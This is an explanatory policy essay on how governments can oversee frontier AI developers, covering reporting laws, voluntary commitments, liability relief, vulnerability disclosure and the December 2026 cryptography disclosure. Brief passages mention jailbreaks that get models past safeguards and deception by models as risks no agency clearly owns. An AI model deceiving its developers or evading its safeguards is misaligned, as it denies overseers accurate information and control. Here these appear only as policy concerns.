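CSET's second recommendation concerned policy levers, the ways a government can change what developers do. It sorted them into three groups: creating visibility and understanding, defining best practices, and incentivizing or enforcing certain behaviour. The later groups depend on the earlier ones. A regulator that doesn't know what models can do has little basis for choosing best practices, and it can't enforce practices that nobody has defined.

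CSET wrote that governments should "encourage—or perhaps require" companies to test their systems and to report dangerous capabilities and real-world threat intelligence (what a company learns about how people misuse its models). CSET left open whether to make this mandatory. The choice matters because a company can decline a voluntary request when a report would embarrass it or delay a product, and those may be the reports a government most needs.

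The roundtable also arranged its levers by stage of AI development, as *Pathways & Ideas* notes. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, had done the same for British policymakers that August, two months before CSET's report appeared. Whittlestone, one of the roundtable's participants, co-wrote the paper, and its three goals are almost the same as CSET's three groups. These are some of the levers it lists:

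| Stage | Visibility and understanding | Best practices | Incentives and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and training | Reports on models; outside audits | Standards for model design and testing | Registering or licensing developers |
| Deployment and use | Sharing incidents; rewards for finding flaws | Checklists before release, monitoring after it | Legal liability; banning autonomous agents from some critical systems |
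| Longer-term spread | Tracking lost jobs | Watermarks on AI-generated content | Screening foreign investment; public computing resources |

Janjeva and colleagues wanted governments to act at the stage where a risk first arises. A flaw in a general-purpose model can reach every product built on it, so fixing the flaw during training protects more people than writing separate rules for each product.

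### Reporting rules

Toner and Fist were more definite about what should come first. After CSET's other workshops that summer, they called measures to improve the government's visibility into frontier AI "shovel-ready", although they thought no complete proposal for regulating it was ready. Their main example was a registry. Nobody could legally sell, buy or use a frontier model until its developer had registered it and told the regulator how much computation went into training it, how it performed on tests, and what safety and security practices the company followed. The regulator would decide what to publish, because some details could help competitors or hackers. Toner and Fist hoped the office running the registry would become a "seed crystal" for a more capable regulator.

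"Skating to Where the Puck Is Going" argued that mandatory tests were premature because experts had not agreed on which tests to run. It favored having developers report the tests they were already running, and turning those into requirements over time.

The United States tried a reporting rule almost at once, in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The order told developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A reporting duty that rests on an executive order is weak because a president can end it without Congress.

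Legislation has lasted better. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Computation threshold | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
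|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California's law is close to the sequence Toner and Fist proposed. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't prescribe particular tests. The state can fine developers that don't follow what they published. The EU went further and requires developers to evaluate their models with standardized methods, a step Toner and Fist thought premature in 2023. Its fines are also much larger for big companies. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million,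 compared with at most $1 million per violation in California.

All three laws use training computation to decide which models to cover. Toner and Fist liked such thresholds because computation is easy to measure and small developers are automatically exempt, but they expected companies to find ways around them. US banks must report transactions above $10,000, and customers have responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. A developer might likewise count a model's training computation in a way that keeps it below the threshold.

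In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

These laws resemble CSET's proposals, but that is weak evidence that CSET influenced them. Janjeva and colleagues had already published much the same ideas, and the White House must have been drafting its order before CSET's report came out. The overview that quotes the report at length comes from Google DeepMind, which co-hosted the roundtable, so it is also weak evidence of the report's reach among legislators.

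### Best practices

CSET thought policy could help standardize how developers test their models. Companies moved first by writing their own rules. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, several developers began publishing protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By 2025, twelve companies had published a policy. Outsiders can use these policies to hold a company to its commitments, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them.

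The US government's latest effort is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe it as a set of voluntary safety commitments. Its four points centre on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CSET had asked for independent audits, among other things. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the commitments are only "morally binding", companies face no fine for breaking them, and Duball concludes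 that the United States is keeping to self-regulation.

Europe has gone furthest towards a common standard. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an overview published in November, found significant gaps in evaluation, verification and accountability across countries.

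### Purchasing, certification and liability

CSET suggested several ways to make companies test and report. The quickest is procurement, since a government can refuse to buy a model whose developer hasn't tested it. This needs no new law, but it works only on companies that want the government's business. The Trump administration has used procurement for a different purpose, with a July 2025 executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

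Certification, another of CSET's options, would let buyers recognize a system that had passed an agreed set of tests. It shares the problem Toner and Fist raised about mandatory assessments. A certificate based on poor tests could do harm by giving customers false confidence.

The most contentious option is to reduce liability for companies that "disclose responsibly". *Pathways & Ideas* describes this as "loosening liability in exchange for transparency", which omits the condition that the disclosure be responsible.

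Suppose a company finds a dangerous flaw in its model. Disclosing it would cost the company *D* in lawsuits and lost business. If the company stays quiet, there is a probability *q* that the flaw comes out anyway, at a cost of *S*. A company that cares only about money will disclose when *D* is less than *q* × *S*. If *D* is $50 million, *q* is 10% and *S* is $200 million, the company stays quiet because the expected cost of silence is only $20 million. If legal relief cut *D* to $10 million, the company would disclose.

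The same relief also lowers what the flaw costs the company. Before, the company's best option cost $20 million, so it would have paid up to that much to avoid the flaw. Now it would pay only up to $10 million. Although the public learns about more flaws, more may also occur.

A government can get the disclosure without this side effect by making silence more expensive. In the same example, protecting employees who report wrongdoing might raise *q* from 10% to 30%. Silence would then cost $60 million, so the company would disclose for $50 million instead, and it would have more reason than before to prevent the flaw. California took roughly this approach in SB 53, which fines companies for failing to report incidents and protects whistleblowers. However, a company facing heavy penalties for hiding flaws may prefer not to look for them.

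Liability relief can still work if companies have to do more than be candid to earn it. Toner and Fist pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that exposes many online companies to liability but shields those that behave responsibly, for example by removing copyrighted material when its owner complains. An AI law could similarly protect developers that test their models properly and act quickly on what they find. Blanket relief looks riskier. At a January 2026 roundtable on AI and cybersecurity, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) repeatedly heard that existing liability structures often reward companies for accumulating risk.

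### The comparison with cybersecurity

PNNL's account of the roundtable traces the idea of liability relief to cybersecurity. It proposes a scheme for AI like the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it wrongly describes as a voluntary process that encourages companies to disclose software flaws without liability. The US government uses the process to decide what to do with flaws it already knows about. Officials weigh the benefit of telling the software's maker, who can then fix the flaw, against the benefit of keeping it secret for spying or law enforcement. CSET's executive summary proposes the liability relief without mentioning the process.

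PNNL's idea is closer to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the details become public after the maker has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adapted this practice to AI capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses. Developers, government agencies and other companies would share reports of such capabilities, so that whoever was best placed to defend against one heard about it early. IAPS noted that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as deception by models, a problem that reporting alone doesn't solve. It also wanted a common vocabulary for reports and a way for independent researchers to submit them.

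Researchers still lack much of this. Barton-Cooper reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model past its safeguards. Those that have one usually require a confidentiality agreement that stops researchers from warning governments or other developers, even when the same jailbreak might work on those developers' models. Each developer also rates the severity of jailbreaks on its own scale.

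PNNL cautions that nobody yet knows how to patch AI systems the way people patch software. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw by rewriting and testing particular lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and no single weight contains the flaw. A developer can train the model to refuse a dangerous request, but the same request worded differently may still succeed. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't make them install the correction.

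A dangerous capability may not be a defect, because a model that can find security flaws for a criminal can also find them for a company that wants to fix them. Disclosing such a capability therefore helps mainly by giving potential victims time to prepare, and the developer has to tell people who can act on the warning.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently had to make such a disclosure. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

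*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs the confusing order in which the news reached the public. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call, while the NSA and two other government offices said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain their findings until Saturday, when they said the findings were unrelated to Monday's attack and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards.

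The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Publishing the December methods would have helped attackers while much of the internet still relied on the affected cryptography. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when no system in use was at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in detail how the company's researchers used a model to weaken a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

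CSET had recommended in 2023 that developers have clear protocols for sharing concerning discoveries with "empowered authorities and other AI developers". Anthropic and OpenAI shared their discoveries with authorities, and by December they were at least coordinating with each other. They haven't said when they told each other, or whether they warned the people who maintain the affected systems.

They also acted without an obvious legal duty. SB 53's rules on urgent reports cover events such as a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. A weakness found in a laboratory doesn't clearly fit any of these. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead cited the companies' promise in the White House Accord to act responsibly. This is the "encourage" half of CSET's sentence, and in this case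 encouragement worked. It might work less well for a discovery that made the company's own product look unsafe.

The comparison with software fits this case better than most AI risks because a patch exists. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. The models that found the weaknesses are harder to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

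The real Vulnerabilities Equities Process is also relevant because the NSA both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so a secret weakness in widely used cryptography is valuable to it. In this case, the NSA pressed for faster upgrades, which would close the weakness. But a company that reports a flaw only to its own government still has to trust that government to put defence first.

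Crisis planning was the weakest part of the week's response. CSET's two-page summary asks policymakers and developers to consider plans for AI accidents. Nothing had gone wrong with a model in this case, but a plan would have settled who spoke to the public and in what order. Caputo and colleagues report that mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies plunged, and a US official assured the public that "people don't need to hoard food". Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that governments in a crisis tend to use arrangements that already exist, so it advises them to set up expert networks and diplomatic back-channels beforehand.

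### Toner's later proposals

In September 2024, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, Toner told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should require developers of high-stakes AI systems to be transparent. She also asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers and clearer rules about who is liable for harm. Her testimony put more emphasis on holding companies accountable than did the roundtable's summary, which had offered them less liability in return for candour.

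CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which she co-wrote in January 2026, extended the case for visibility to the companies' own research. Rules that apply when a company releases a model reveal little about how much of the next model's development AI has taken over. The report favoured more transparency about this, so that policymakers would not have to rely on what companies chose to disclose.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has asked Congress to act on similar ideas. It wants a law on how companies manage the risks of automated AI research, with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly.
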